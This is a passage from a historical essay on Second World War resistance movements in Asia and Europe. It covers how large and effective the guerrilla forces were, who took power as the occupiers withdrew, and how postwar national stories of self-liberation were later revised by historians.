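The army's early letters recognising a unit often omitted its strength, and commanders could add replacements to the payroll without submitting a new roster. A man who joined in the spring of 1945 could therefore appear on the same list as one who had been in the hills since 1942.

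The inflation was probably much worse on Luzon than elsewhere. The army recognised about 95,000 guerrillas in the southern islands, where the four commands in the table had about 77,000 fighters even without Cebu, Bohol and Samar. On Luzon it recognised about 200,000, but Volckmann's force, one of the largest there, numbered only 18,000 two months after the landing. The two rounded totals add up to more than 260,715, so at least one is too high.

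The list left out some genuine resisters too. The army decided not to recognise women other than nurses, although a few were recognised because American staff did not realise their names were female. People who had only hidden or fed guerrillas could not expect recognition either. The list is therefore a poor measure of how many Filipinos resisted, and an even less reliable measure of how many fought before the Americans returned.

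### Kachins, Karens and the Burmese army

The Allies' most reliable guerrillas in Burma came from peoples who distrusted the Burmese nationalists. The Kachins of the far north and the Karens of the eastern hills and the delta had long supplied soldiers to the British. In 1942 nationalist troops who had entered the country with the Japanese killed many Karen civilians, which gave the Karens another reason to help Britain.

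Detachment 101, a unit of the American OSS, worked from north-eastern India and recruited mainly Kachins. It received its supplies by airdrop and had about 10,000 members at its peak. Kachins ambushed patrols, rescued airmen and found targets for American bombers. In May 1944 a Kachin guide led American and Chinese troops through the jungle to the airfield at Myitkyina. The troops captured the airfield by surprise, but they did not take the town until August.

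The detachment reported killing more than 5,000 Japanese while losing a few hundred of its own people. Ambushers usually lose fewer men than their victims, but such totals should be treated with the same caution as Volckmann's. The detachment's work scouting for and guiding Allied troops is easier to confirm because those troops left their own records.

Force 136, the South-East Asian branch of Britain's SOE, worked with the Karens. Hugh Seagrim, a British officer, had stayed in their hills after the retreat of 1942. In 1944 the Japanese tortured and killed villagers while hunting for him. He gave himself up to stop it, and they executed him. From February 1945 SOE parachuted in many more officers and weapons and armed perhaps 12,000 Karens.

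In April these Karens delayed a Japanese division that was trying to reach the town of Toungoo before the British and Indian army. They blew up bridges and ambushed its columns on the hill road. Allied tanks reached Toungoo first, which helped the army advance towards Rangoon before the monsoon made the roads impassable. As with sabotage in Europe, the attacks mattered most when an army could exploit the delay within days.

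The Burmese nationalist army, by contrast, began on Japan's side. Japan had trained Aung San and other young nationalists in 1941, and they raised troops who joined the invasion. In August 1943 Japan declared Burma independent but kept real control, and Aung San became defence minister. A year later, he and other nationalists secretly allied with the communists against Japan.

On 27 March 1945 Aung San's army of about 10,000 men turned on the Japanese. British and Indian troops had already won the decisive battle, taking Meiktila early that month and Mandalay a week before the revolt. General William Slim, the British commander, later told Aung San that he had changed sides only because the British were winning. Aung San replied that there would have been little point otherwise.

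Aung San's change of sides was more than opportunism, since he had wanted independence throughout and Japan had not delivered it. An earlier revolt might also have destroyed his army. But because the revolt came late, it can explain only some of the speed and cost of the Japanese retreat, and very little of why Japan lost Burma.

### Malaya's guerrillas wait for a landing

As the Japanese advanced through Malaya in 1941–42, British officers trained about 165 communists and sent them into the jungle. They became the core of the Malayan People's Anti-Japanese Army, most of whose members were ethnic Chinese. Its leader, Lai Teck, was secretly working for the Japanese. In September 1942 the Japanese surprised a meeting of senior communists near Kuala Lumpur and killed many of them.

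Force 136 officers reached Malaya by submarine in 1943 and agreed to supply the guerrillas in return for help when the Allies invaded. But their radios did not work reliably until early 1945, and aircraft could not deliver weapons in quantity until then. By August the guerrillas had perhaps 6,000 to 7,000 members. The British planned to land in September, but Japan surrendered first, so no one ever tested how much the guerrillas could have helped.

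### China's regular armies and communist guerrillas

China fought by far the largest war against Japan, but much of it was conventional warfare by regular armies rather than resistance in the sense used for France or the Philippines. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government moved to Chongqing, in the unoccupied south-west, and its armies, millions strong, held a front against Japan for eight years. Like the Red Army in Belarus, they were the forces of a partly occupied state.

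The communists' Eighth Route Army and New Fourth Army officially belonged to the national army but largely fought behind Japanese lines, where they moved among villages, set up local governments and recruited militias. This made them closer to an internal resistance, although they too depended on unoccupied land. Their headquarters was at Yan'an, in the north-west, which the Japanese bombed but never captured.

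The Chinese communists' largest attack on the Japanese, the Hundred Regiments offensive, began across north China on 20 August 1940 under Peng Dehuai. Troops tore up railways, blew up bridges and damaged the Jingxing coal mine. In the next phase they attacked Japanese blockhouses and lost far more men than in the first. The Japanese then counter-attacked until the end of the year. The communists claimed more than 20,000 Japanese casualties, a figure that Japanese records do not support.

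The offensive showed the Japanese how strong the communists had become. Over the next two years they sent large forces through the communist districts, built thousands of blockhouses and massacred villagers at places such as Panjiayu. By the communists' own count, the population under their control in north China fell from 44 million to 25 million and the Eighth Route Army shrank from 400,000 men to about 300,000. The communists did not try another offensive on that scale while Japan was strong. From 1943 they recovered, partly through land reform and careful organisation and partly because Japan needed troops elsewhere.

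In December 1941 Japan had about 51 divisions. About 21 were in China, excluding Manchuria, and only 10 or 11 took part in the conquest of South-East Asia. When Japan surrendered, it still had about 1.05 million troops in China, again excluding Manchuria, where a separate army faced the Soviet Union.

The regular Chinese armies deserve more of the credit for keeping Japanese troops in China, because Japan needed field divisions to fight them. The communists kept many of the garrisons in the north busy. But Japan would have needed some troops to hold the cities and railways in any case, and it lacked the ships to send a million men to the Pacific islands and supply them there.

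China tied down many Japanese troops but could not drive them out. In 1944, nearly seven years after the fighting began, Japan used roughly half a million men in its largest offensive of the war and overran much of central and southern China.

### Towns freed before the Allies came or Japan surrendered

| Country | Main centre | Freed earlier by local forces? |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Manila: American troops took it in February and March 1945 | Some provincial towns, including Laoag and Masbate |
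| Burma | Rangoon: the Japanese left in late April 1945, and Indian troops landed on 3 May | No major centre |
| Malaya | Kuala Lumpur and Singapore: Japanese until the surrender | No major centre |
| China | Nanjing, Shanghai and Beijing: Japanese until the surrender | Regular armies retook Nanning, Liuzhou and Guilin between May and July 1945; guerrillas took only smaller towns |

Laoag, on Luzon's north-west coast, shows what local forces could do. Volckmann's men entered it on 15 February 1945 with no American division nearby, and the Japanese garrison of about 2,000 retreated. But the American army had landed about 240 kilometres to the south five weeks earlier, and Yamashita was already concentrating his best troops in the mountains. In southern China, the regular armies retook their three cities largely because Japan was pulling troops back to meet expected American landings and a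 possible Soviet attack.

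## Who took power when the occupier left

When Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, its soldiers still held Seoul, Hanoi, Saigon, Singapore and Jakarta, and Allied troops were weeks away from most of these cities. People who had done little to defeat Japan could now decide who governed, if they took over the government offices first and held them.

A resistance movement's chances of taking power depended largely on how much time passed between the occupier losing control and a successor taking over, and on what the arriving outside power wanted. A gap of a few weeks gave local organisers time to appoint officials, collect weapons and win over the police. The outside power might intend to rule the country itself, restore colonial rule, install a friendly government, or hand over to local people and leave.

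### The wait for Allied troops in Asia

General MacArthur prolonged the wait for Allied troops by forbidding landings until Japan formally surrendered on 2 September. Lord Louis Mountbatten, the Allied commander in South-East Asia, had also just become responsible for Java and southern Indochina, and he was short of troops and ships. Marr, a historian of Vietnam, explains that Allied leaders had assigned the Chinese to accept the Japanese surrender in northern Indochina and the British to accept it in the south.

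The table counts days from 15 August to the arrival of the first substantial Allied force.

| City | Allied force | Days | Who governed in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | British and Indian, 5 September | 21 | The Japanese |
| Hanoi | Chinese, about 9 September | 25 | The Viet Minh, from 19 August |
| Seoul | American, 9 September | 25 | Japanese officials, with Korean committees beside them |
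| Saigon | British and Indian, 13 September | 29 | A communist-led coalition, from 25 August |
| Jakarta | British and Indian, 29 September | 45 | The Japanese, with Indonesian nationalists taking over offices |

Allied troops reached Hanoi only four days after they reached Singapore, so the delay alone cannot explain why Hanoi had a revolution and Singapore did not. The Japanese in Singapore kept control until the British landed. In Hanoi they did not defend the government they had set up, and the power vacuum there lasted four days.

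### How the Viet Minh took Hanoi

Five months before it surrendered, Japan had removed the French colonial authorities, the Viet Minh's most dangerous opponent. The French had executed or imprisoned the communist party's southern leaders after a failed uprising there in 1940.

American carrier aircraft raided the Vietnamese coast in January 1945. According to Tønnesson's *The August Revolution of 1945*, the raid convinced Japan that an invasion was coming and that the French army would help the invaders. On 9 March Japanese troops seized French offices, radio stations and barracks. They had the emperor, Bảo Đại, declare Vietnam independent, and he appointed a scholar, Trần Trọng Kim, as prime minister. But Japan had too few administrators to replace the French, so large parts of the country had almost no government. Tønnesson thinks that without the Japanese coup there would have been no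 revolution in August, or the French would have crushed it.

He also suggests that President Roosevelt, who did not want France to recover Indochina, may have deliberately lured Japan into the coup. American code-breakers had read the Japanese plan, and nobody warned de Gaulle's government. This is weak evidence of a plot, since the Americans may have kept quiet to protect their source.

Three days after the coup, Trường Chinh, the communist party's general secretary, issued instructions to prepare an uprising for when Allied troops landed. Couriers took the instructions to party branches across the north and part of the centre. The party had only about 5,000 members, so it worked through the Viet Minh, the wider independence front Ho Chi Minh had founded in 1941.

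The famine of 1944–45 brought the Viet Minh far more supporters. Estimates of the death toll range from one to two million, with most deaths in the north. The Japanese had requisitioned rice, floods had ruined crops, and American attacks had sunk boats that could have carried surplus rice from the south. The Viet Minh organised crowds to break into French and Japanese rice stores, which gave hungry villagers a much stronger reason to support it than a programme for independence did.

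On 13 August, with Japan close to surrender, Ho gathered delegates at Tân Trào, in the hills about 130 kilometres from Hanoi. They called a general insurrection but could not get the order to distant branches in time. Activists in Hanoi acted without it. They held demonstrations to find out whether the Japanese would shoot, and when the troops did nothing, a crowd stormed the residence of the former French governor of the north on 19 August. Most of the activists had no weapons, and the rest carried arms such as spears, machetes and hunting rifles. People in other towns heard the news and did the same.

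Ho's small army was besieging a Japanese post at Thái Nguyên, north of the capital, and entered Hanoi only after the activists had taken it. Bảo Đại abdicated on 30 August, and on 2 September Ho proclaimed the Democratic Republic of Vietnam.

### What the American team contributed

The Japanese coup had also silenced the agents in Indochina who sent American bombers weather reports and targets. Charles Fenn, an OSS officer in the Chinese city of Kunming, needed replacements quickly and met Ho on 17 March. Bergin (2018), writing in the CIA's journal, reports that Ho asked General Claire Chennault, who commanded the American air force in China, for a signed photograph, and asked Fenn for six new pistols. Back in Vietnam, Ho showed the photograph to rival leaders and gave each of them a pistol, and they assumed that Chennault had sent the pistols.

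The Americans got what they wanted too. By the end of June, Ho and a colleague of Fenn's had built a new intelligence network, and the Viet Minh eventually helped rescue 17 airmen.

In July a small OSS group called the Deer Team parachuted into Ho's camp to train guerrillas. Its medic treated Ho, who was dangerously ill, though the team's commander was not sure Ho would have died otherwise. Bartholomew-Feis's *The OSS in Vietnam, 1945* describes lessons with bazookas, carbines and grenades. According to Bergin, the team chose 40 men from 110 recruits and trained them for one week before Japan surrendered. DocsTeach, a collection of American archive documents, gives the number as 200, which may include everyone under arms at the camp.

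The journalist David Halberstam wrote that the Allies had dropped 5,000 weapons to the Viet Minh that summer. Bergin finds no source for this and thinks the Americans supplied fewer than 200. Even 5,000 weapons would not explain the seizure of Hanoi, because the people who carried it out were not at the camp. The American connection probably did more to strengthen Ho's position within the independence movement. Fenn believed it had made Ho the unquestioned leader, but Fenn had recruited Ho and may have overrated his own part.

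### Two armies of occupation in Vietnam

The Chinese army that entered northern Vietnam had perhaps 200,000 men and could have removed Ho's government within days. But its commanders did not want to restore the French and found it easier to leave the new officials in place. They did bring their own Vietnamese nationalist parties, and Ho gave these seats in parliament and some ministries. In November 1945 he also officially dissolved the communist party. The Chinese began to leave after Ho signed an agreement with France in March 1946. The Viet Minh then broke the rival parties with arrests and assassinations.

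In Saigon the communists were weaker and had split into two factions. They shared power with other groups, including two religious movements with their own armies. General Douglas Gracey landed on 13 September, according to the National Army Museum, and regarded the French as the lawful government. He released and armed French prisoners (about 1,400, according to *This Day In History*), who seized the city's public buildings ten days after he arrived. Gracey also ordered Japanese troops, whom he had come to disarm, to help fight the Vietnamese.

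*Vietnam 1945*, a London Review of Books review of Marr's work, describes Vietnam in August 1945 as a united country under Viet Minh control. That was nearly true in the north. In the south, the coalition governed for about four weeks and collapsed when the first outside army with different aims arrived.

The events in Saigon convinced Ho that negotiation might fail. Marr shows in *Vietnam* that Ho kept bargaining with France while telling his lieutenants to prepare for a war without allies. That war began in Hanoi in December 1946.

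### Indonesia and the battle of Surabaya

Indonesia's new leaders had mostly worked with the Japanese. Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta had made speeches for them and recruited labourers, and they were preparing for the independence that Japan had promised. Young militants thought that independence granted by a defeated Japan would be worthless. They abducted the two men on 16 August and demanded an immediate declaration, which Sukarno read out the next morning. Resistance in the ordinary sense therefore played little part in founding the republic.

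Indonesia's armed independence movement owed much to Japanese military training. Indische Kamparchieven, an archive on the wartime internment camps, notes that tens of thousands of young Indonesians had served in paramilitary units under the Japanese. Japan disbanded the main units within days of surrendering, but the men could soon regroup. No Allied army arrived for six weeks, which gave them time to obtain weapons, sometimes by attacking Japanese depots and sometimes with a Japanese officer's consent.

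The Dutch expected to return as rulers. According to the Huygens Institute, their officials travelled with the Allied forces in military uniform and were to take over from the British after the first phase of the occupation. Mountbatten had expected little opposition. Captain and Sinke find that new information in late September persuaded him that the nationalists were far stronger and more popular than he had thought. He decided to hold only a few key cities, from which his troops could disarm the Japanese and evacuate prisoners and internees.

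Even this limited task led to fighting. The Gurkha Museum's *After Victory III* describes a battalion that landed on Java on 16 October and marched to Semarang, where the Japanese were already fighting Indonesians. The Gurkhas came under fire in the streets and lost two men.

At Surabaya, in eastern Java, Indonesians had taken most of the Japanese garrison's weapons before a British Indian brigade landed in late October. British aircraft then dropped leaflets ordering the Indonesians to disarm, and thousands of fighters attacked the brigade's scattered posts. Sukarno flew in to arrange a ceasefire, but the British commander, Brigadier Aubertin Mallaby, was shot during a confused confrontation on 30 October. On 10 November a full division attacked with tanks, aircraft and naval guns, and took about three weeks to clear the city. Estimates of the Indonesian dead range from 6,300 to more than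 16,000.

The Indonesians lost the battle, but the British learned from it how hard reconquering Java for the Dutch would be. Britain pressed the Dutch to negotiate and withdrew its last troops in November 1946. The Dutch then launched two large offensives. They recognised Indonesia in December 1949, after American officials threatened to cut off aid. In Indonesia, the strength of the local movement changed what the outside power was willing to attempt.

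### Korea between two occupiers

Japanese officials in Seoul feared for their safety after the surrender. On 15 August they asked Lyuh Woon-hyung, a popular left-wing nationalist, to help keep order, and he agreed on condition that they release political prisoners. Koreans then formed committees in most towns and counties that took over policing, food distribution and sometimes Japanese property. On 6 September delegates in Seoul proclaimed the People's Republic of Korea.

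The Americans landed two days later. General John Hodge, their commander, refused to recognise the republic, which he considered a communist front. He briefly kept senior Japanese officials at their posts. His military government outlawed the republic in December and gradually removed the local committees. In the autumn of 1946 strikes and riots spread across the south, partly over rice collections and the police, many of whom had served Japan. Police and American troops put them down.

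Soviet troops had reached Pyongyang on 24 August. They recognised the committees in the north, but put communists in the important posts and removed leaders who objected. In February 1946 they placed the committees under a central body headed by Kim Il Sung, who had spent the last years of the war in the Soviet Union. In both halves of Korea the arriving army decided who governed. The committees had not fought Japan and had hardly any weapons, so they could do little to resist when either army overruled them.

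### The guerrillas' weeks in Malaya

Malaya's communist guerrillas had several thousand armed members, more than the Viet Minh had in Hanoi. When the Japanese pulled back to the larger towns, the guerrillas came out of the jungle and took over many villages and small towns. They flew their flags over police stations, held public trials and killed people they accused of collaborating. Most of the guerrillas were Chinese and many of their victims were Malay. In some districts, Malays attacked Chinese villages in revenge.

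The Malayan Communist Party did not declare independence or attack the British. Its leader, Lai Teck, told members to cooperate with them. He had been an informer for the British before he worked for Japan, so his advice can hardly count as an honest judgement. Still, an uprising would probably have failed. Mountbatten already had an invasion force at sea, and few Malays wanted a Chinese communist government.

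The British landed at Penang on 3 September and set up a military administration within days. In December the guerrillas paraded, handed in weapons and received a cash payment, although they had hidden many guns in the jungle. According to the National Army Museum, the British quickly re-established colonial rule in Malaya and Burma.

### How long independence took

| Country | Independence | Fighting in between or soon after |
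|---|---|---|
| Philippines | July 1946 | None against the United States |
| Burma | January 1948 | None on a large scale against Britain; civil war followed |
| Korea | August–September 1948, as two states | War of 1950–53 killed two to three million people |
| Indonesia | December 1949 | About 100,000 Indonesians and 5,000 Dutch soldiers dead |
| Vietnam | 1954, divided; reunited in 1976 | Several hundred thousand dead by 1954, several million by 1975 |
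| Malaya | August 1957 | About 11,000 dead in a communist insurgency from 1948 |

The death tolls are rough estimates, and the Korean and later Vietnamese wars had causes well beyond the events of August 1945. The dates at the top of the table are easier to interpret. The Philippines became independent first because the United States kept its pre-war promise of independence, so Filipino guerrillas did not have to fight the Americans for it.

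### Soviet rule in Poland

Liberation left almost no power vacuum in Poland. The Polish underground had its own courts, schools and civil officials ready to govern, but Stalin had prepared another government, the Polish Committee of National Liberation. It announced itself at Chełm on 22 July 1944 and moved to nearby Lublin a few days later. Communists controlled the committee, and Soviet security police followed the front line to protect it.

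The Lublin committee won some support by redistributing large estates to peasants, but its main strength was that nobody could operate openly without Soviet permission. The arrests at Wilno had shown what would happen to the Home Army, and the defeat in Warsaw had destroyed its best units. Leopold Okulicki, the Home Army's last commander, formally dissolved it in January 1945.

In March the Soviet general Ivan Serov invited the remaining underground leaders to talks about joining a new government. The Soviets imprisoned sixteen of them in Moscow and tried them in June on charges that included helping Germany. Okulicki received ten years and died in custody. Zbigniew Stypułkowski, who had refused to confess during months of interrogation, received four months. During the trial, Polish politicians were also in Moscow, negotiating a coalition. Stanisław Mikołajczyk, the former prime minister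 in exile, joined it as a deputy prime minister. In July Britain and the United States recognised the coalition and withdrew recognition from the government in London.

Mikołajczyk hoped to win the free elections that Stalin had promised at Yalta. His Polish People's Party soon had more members than the communists. Before the vote of 19 January 1947, the authorities arrested many of its candidates and cancelled its lists in ten of the 52 districts. Officials then falsified the count. The official result gave the communist-led bloc 80 per cent of the vote and 394 of 444 seats, and Mikołajczyk's party 28. He fled the country that October.

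Some former Home Army soldiers and other partisans had gone back to the forests. By common estimates, 150,000 to 200,000 people belonged to the armed underground at its peak. After an amnesty in early 1947, only a few hundred remained under arms.

### The forest war in the Baltic states

The Soviet Union had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, lost them to Germany in 1941 and retook most of their territory in 1944. It treated them as Soviet republics, so there was no government to negotiate over. Tens of thousands of men fled to the forests to avoid arrest or conscription. Lithuania had about 30,000 partisans at the peak, over one per cent of its population and at least as large a share as the Home Army had in Poland.

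In 1944 and 1945 the Lithuanian partisans fought in large bands and held some rural districts. Soviet security troops destroyed these bands, and the survivors split into small groups that lived in underground bunkers, printed newspapers and killed local officials. They expected a war between the Soviet Union and the West. Radio broadcasts encouraged this hope, and from 1949 Britain's SIS landed agents on the coast by fast boat. The Soviet security service had already penetrated the networks that received them. It used captured radios to deceive London, much as the Germans had done in the Netherlands.

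The Soviet authorities also attacked the partisans' food supply. In March 1949 they deported more than 90,000 people from the three countries, many of them farmers and partisans' families, and forced most of the remaining farmers into collectives. By 1953 organised resistance had ended. About 20,000 Lithuanian partisans had died, along with some 13,000 people on the Soviet side.

The Baltic war shows what could happen to a resistance movement when no outside army came. The partisans had weapons, local support and nearly a decade, but they never drove the Soviet Union out of any town for long. The Baltic countries were difficult places for any guerrilla movement to succeed because they were small, fairly flat and bordered a state that had just won a world war. They regained independence in 1990–91 without a foreign invasion, but only when the Soviet government was breaking up.

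### Greece from October to December 1944

The Greek communists could probably have taken Athens when the Germans left on 12 October 1944. They led the National People's Liberation Army (ELAS), which had around 50,000 fighters and held most of the countryside. Only a few British troops arrived in the first days. But in September ELAS had agreed to serve under a British general, Ronald Scobie, and its political wing had accepted six ministries in the government of Georgios Papandreou, who returned from exile on 18 October.

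Stalin did not encourage the Greek communists to break this agreement. When he and Churchill discussed shares of influence in the Balkans on 9 October, Churchill proposed that Britain have 90 per cent in Greece. The party's leaders may not have known about the conversation, but they could see that the Red Army had stopped at the Bulgarian border.

The coalition broke down over who would keep an army. Papandreou and Scobie wanted ELAS to disband. The communists wanted the royalist units that had returned from abroad to disband too, and the communist ministers resigned. On 3 December police in Athens fired on a large demonstration and killed more than a dozen people. ELAS began attacking police stations.

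For about two weeks the British held little more than the centre of Athens. Churchill then moved divisions from the Italian front, and ELAS withdrew in early January 1945. It had lost support by executing hostages during the fighting. In February it agreed to disarm. Right-wing bands then attacked its former members, and a full civil war followed from 1946 to 1949.

ELAS was the strongest force in Greece, but British troops with reinforcements nearby still beat it in a month. Britain did not want to govern Greece itself, but it insisted on deciding who would be kept out of power. The communists' decision in October to wait therefore hurt them, but seizing Athens earlier would only have started the same battle sooner, unless Churchill had decided it was not worth fighting.

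### De Gaulle's officials in France

American planners had prepared a military administration for France like the one in Italy, an enemy country. Roosevelt distrusted de Gaulle and argued that only an election could show whom the French wanted. The Allies trained civil affairs officers and printed special banknotes for the invasion, which de Gaulle denounced as counterfeit.

De Gaulle had officials ready before the first town was liberated. His committee in Algiers chose a commissioner for each region and a prefect for each department, many from the Resistance. On 14 June 1944 he crossed to Normandy for a day, spoke in Bayeux and left François Coulet there as commissioner. Coulet replaced the Vichy sub-prefect and began giving orders. The British and American officers there needed someone to run the food supply and the police, and found it easier to use him than to govern through interpreters.

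France was not as close to foreign rule as Gaullists later claimed. Eisenhower wanted his troops to fight Germany rather than administer French towns, and his staff had already planned to work with French authorities where they could. Roosevelt still withheld full recognition from de Gaulle's government until October.

The Resistance affected who took power in France. In 1943 its main movements and parties had formed a national council that accepted de Gaulle's leadership, so when his commissioners arrived, local resisters usually obeyed them. If each group had backed its own candidate for prefect, Allied officers would have had more reason to take charge themselves. French communists had armed militias in many towns, and in late October 1944 de Gaulle ordered them to disband. Maurice Thorez, the party's leader, returned from Moscow a month later and told members to accept the order.

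### One-party rule in Yugoslavia and Albania

Tito could govern without anyone's permission because his army held most of Yugoslavia and few Soviet troops stayed for long. Under Allied pressure he admitted a few politicians from the exiled government, but they resigned within months. In the election of November 1945, voters could only support his People's Front or put their ballot in a separate box for votes against it. The new assembly abolished the monarchy. Partisan units had by then killed tens of thousands of captured soldiers and civilians, many of them after the war in Europe had ended. In 1946 a court sentenced Mihailović to death.

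In Albania Hoxha's front was the only real choice in the election of December 1945. He held power until he died in 1985.

Tito in Yugoslavia and Hoxha in Albania were both communists, and at first they eagerly copied Soviet institutions. Their independence showed when they quarrelled with Moscow. In 1948 Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the alliance of communist parties and expected Tito's colleagues to replace him. They didn't, and Tito's police arrested those who sided with Stalin. Stalin had no troops in the country and did not invade. Hoxha broke with the Soviet Union in 1961 and also stayed in power.

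### Whether a strong movement protected a country from its liberator

| Country | Resistance when the occupier left | What the arriving power wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | Largest army in the country | A friendly communist government | Independent one-party state |
| Albania | Largest army in the country | No Allied army stayed | Independent one-party state |
| France | United behind de Gaulle | A secure base for the war on Germany | Elected French government |
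| Greece | Largest army in the country | A government without communist control | British victory over ELAS |
| Poland | Large, but badly damaged in 1944 | A dependent government | Soviet-controlled state |
| Baltic states | Tens of thousands of partisans | Annexation | Soviet rule until 1990–91 |

A strong internal movement did not always protect a country from its liberator. Yugoslavia is the best case of one that did, because the army and police owed their positions to Tito, which allowed him to defy Stalin. In Greece, the resistance army ELAS was the largest force in the country but still lost, and Poland's underground, one of the biggest in Europe, did not take power either. The Red Army mostly left Yugoslavia, whereas Churchill sent more divisions to Greece and the Soviet Union kept troops in Poland for decades.

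The absence of foreign troops did not guarantee independence either. Soviet and American forces left Czechoslovakia at the end of 1945, but the country's own large communist party took full power in February 1948 and followed Moscow closely.

The evidence better fits the more limited claim that a movement could make itself harder to overrule, which mattered where the arriving power had only a moderate interest in the country. The British gave up the idea of reconquering Java when they saw how hard it would be. Stalin was willing to commit far more to Poland, which lay on the route to Germany. Local strength also counted for less when the liberator found the movement politically unacceptable, as Stalin did the Home Army and Churchill did ELAS. The French Resistance had an easier task because its leader and Eisenhower wanted much the same thing in the summer of 1944.

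Protection from a foreign power also did not mean people could choose their rulers. Poles voted in a partly free election in 1989. Yugoslavs first had elections with real opposition parties in 1990, and Albanians in 1991.

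## National stories of self-liberation and their correction by historians

On the evening of 25 August 1944, a few hours after the German garrison in Paris surrendered, General de Gaulle spoke at the city hall. In the text printed in Theatrum Belli's *18-25 août 1944*, he called Paris "liberated by itself, liberated by its people", with the help of the French armies and the support of all France. He mentioned the Allies only later and in passing, referring to the help of "our dear and admirable allies" in driving the Germans out of the country. He did not mention the US 4th Infantry Division, which had entered the city that morning, or the foreigners in his own forces. The company that reached the city hall on the night of 24 August consisted mainly of Spanish Republicans, according to The National Archives' *Paris fights today so that France can speak tomorrow*.

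Three days earlier, the city's liberation committee had made much the same claim in L'Humanité's *The Parisian Liberation Committee to the People of Paris!* (1944), promising that a Paris "liberated by Parisians" would greet the Allies. The committee also announced that Allied and French troops were at the gates, although Eisenhower only agreed that day to send Leclerc's division.

The committee wanted the Republic proclaimed at the city hall, but when de Gaulle arrived he refused, because he held that it had never ceased to exist. On this view, Vichy had been an illegal interlude, and the French state was not responsible for what it did.

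### What governments gained from the story

Nobody had elected de Gaulle, and his claim to rule would have been weaker if Americans had freed Paris. According to Chemins de mémoire's *Août 1944*, he had said as early as June 1942 that French forces should free the city.

De Gaulle also had to govern people who had not all supported him. Stuttaford notes that a crowd cheered Pétain outside Notre-Dame on 26 April 1944, and another cheered de Gaulle on his way there on 26 August. The estimates he quotes, one million and two million, look high for a city of fewer than three million people, but many Parisians probably cheered both men, and they would not have to explain this if the whole nation was said to have resisted.

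The story supported France's claim to a place among the victors. Its army had lost to Germany in six weeks in 1940, yet in 1945 France obtained an occupation zone in Germany and a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. It owed these mostly to Churchill, who wanted a strong ally on the continent. In June 1945 the British embassy in Paris predicted that the French "would very soon forget what had been done for them", a remark that Wieviorka quotes in History News Network's *International Resistance in World War 2 Europe*. Italy had entered the war on Germany's side, and its governments similarly pointed to the partisans when they asked for a lenient peace treaty.

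Governments also found it easier to honour officials as resisters than to replace them. The Paris police rounded up Jews for the Germans in 1942, then rose against the Germans in August 1944, and de Gaulle awarded them the Legion of Honour that October. In 1949 a French court convicted René Bousquet, who had negotiated the round-up with the SS, but lifted his punishment at once because he had also helped the Resistance.

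Communist parties used the history of resistance to justify their claim to power. French communists called theirs the party of the 75,000 shot, although the Germans formally executed fewer than 5,000 people of all parties in France, not counting the massacres and summary killings of 1944. The CIA's *Review European Resistance Movements* describes a conference of resistance historians at which delegations from the Soviet bloc said the Soviet Union and the communist parties deserved most of the credit. The reviewer worked for the other side in the Cold War, so his summary of their motives may be biased.

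### How the French account changed

Until the late 1960s, the French had two flattering accounts of the occupation. De Gaulle's supporters said almost everyone had resisted, and Pétain's defenders said he had shielded the French at home while de Gaulle fought abroad. Robert Aron's 1954 history of Vichy made the second account respectable. Aron could not use most government archives, so he relied heavily on what Vichy's ministers and officials had said at their own trials.

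For his 1969 television documentary *The Sorrow and the Pity*, Marcel Ophuls interviewed people who had lived through the occupation, many of them in Clermont-Ferrand, including resisters, shopkeepers, former German soldiers and a Frenchman who had joined the SS. French state television refused to show the film, which opened in a Paris cinema in 1971 and did not reach French television until 1981. Lynch and Guirao (2011), in *The implicit theory of historical change*, call it a "near fatal blow" to the official account, but add that some French authors had already published similar findings. The film therefore changed public belief more than specialist knowledge.

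The American historian Robert Paxton provided much stronger evidence in 1972. Using German records captured by the Allies, including reports of talks with French ministers, he showed that Vichy had repeatedly offered more cooperation than Germany asked for. He also showed that Vichy had begun its own persecution of Jews without waiting for orders. These findings badly damaged the idea of Pétain as a shield. German diplomats sometimes exaggerated French goodwill to make themselves look successful, but unlike Aron's witnesses, they were not defending themselves in a French court.

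In *The Vichy Syndrome* (1987), Henry Rousso used ceremonies, films and trials to trace how Gaullists had played down Vichy and treated the Resistance as if it were the whole nation. Later historians studied the people this national story had left out. In *Fighters in the Shadows*, according to Times Higher Education, Robert Gildea found many factions with different aims, including Jewish groups and exiled Spaniards. Women were largely missing from the official honours. Moorehead counts six among the 1,036 people whom de Gaulle named Companions of the Liberation.

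French presidents were slower to change their position. François Mitterrand refused to apologise for Vichy's crimes because, he argued, Vichy had not been the Republic. De Gaulle had argued much the same in 1944. On 16 July 1995, the anniversary of the Paris round-up, Mitterrand's successor Jacques Chirac said that the French state had assisted the occupiers in their crimes. By then a court had convicted Paul Touvier, a member of Vichy's militia, of crimes against humanity. In 1998 another court convicted Maurice Papon, who had helped organise deportations as an official in Bordeaux and later became a government minister. Prosecutors used papers from his own office as evidence.

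### The Dutch, Italian and Yugoslav accounts

Few people could claim that the Netherlands had freed itself, so the Dutch story was mainly about how people had behaved during the occupation. In the early 1960s Loe de Jong, who directed the state institute for war documentation, presented a television series that showed a few traitors and a people broadly united behind the resistance. In 1965 Jacques Presser published a history of the murder of the Dutch Jews, using official records, diaries and letters. He described in detail how Dutch officials and police had helped.

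In 1983 the historian Hans Blom urged his colleagues to stop sorting people into good and bad and to study how most people had adapted. *Private battles, public front* (Richards, 2007) describes a European research project that took a similar approach to daily life under occupation. In January 2025 the Dutch national archive put online the names of about 425,000 people the authorities had investigated for collaboration. Most never came before a court, so the list cannot serve as a count of collaborators.

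Italy celebrates its liberation on 25 April, the day in 1945 when the partisans' committee in Milan called for a general rising. The German surrender in Italy took effect a week later. In 1991 Claudio Pavone, a historian who had been in the resistance, argued that its members had fought a civil war against Italian fascists as well as a war against Germany, and that some had also fought a class war. Until then, mainly neo-fascists had used the term "civil war".

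Much of the new Italian evidence came to light because of a trial. In 1994 American journalists found Erich Priebke, an SS officer who had taken part in the Ardeatine Caves massacre, living in Argentina. While preparing the case against him, a military prosecutor in Rome discovered 695 files on German and fascist crimes that officials had shelved in 1960. The officials probably wanted to avoid embarrassing West Germany, by then an ally, and to discourage other countries from demanding the extradition of Italians accused of crimes in the Balkans.

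Italian revisionists also made mistakes. Malcolm Gaskill, reviewing Kochanski, reports that many Italians thought the partisans who bombed the German police in Rome could have prevented the reprisal massacre by giving themselves up, although the Germans announced it only after carrying it out.

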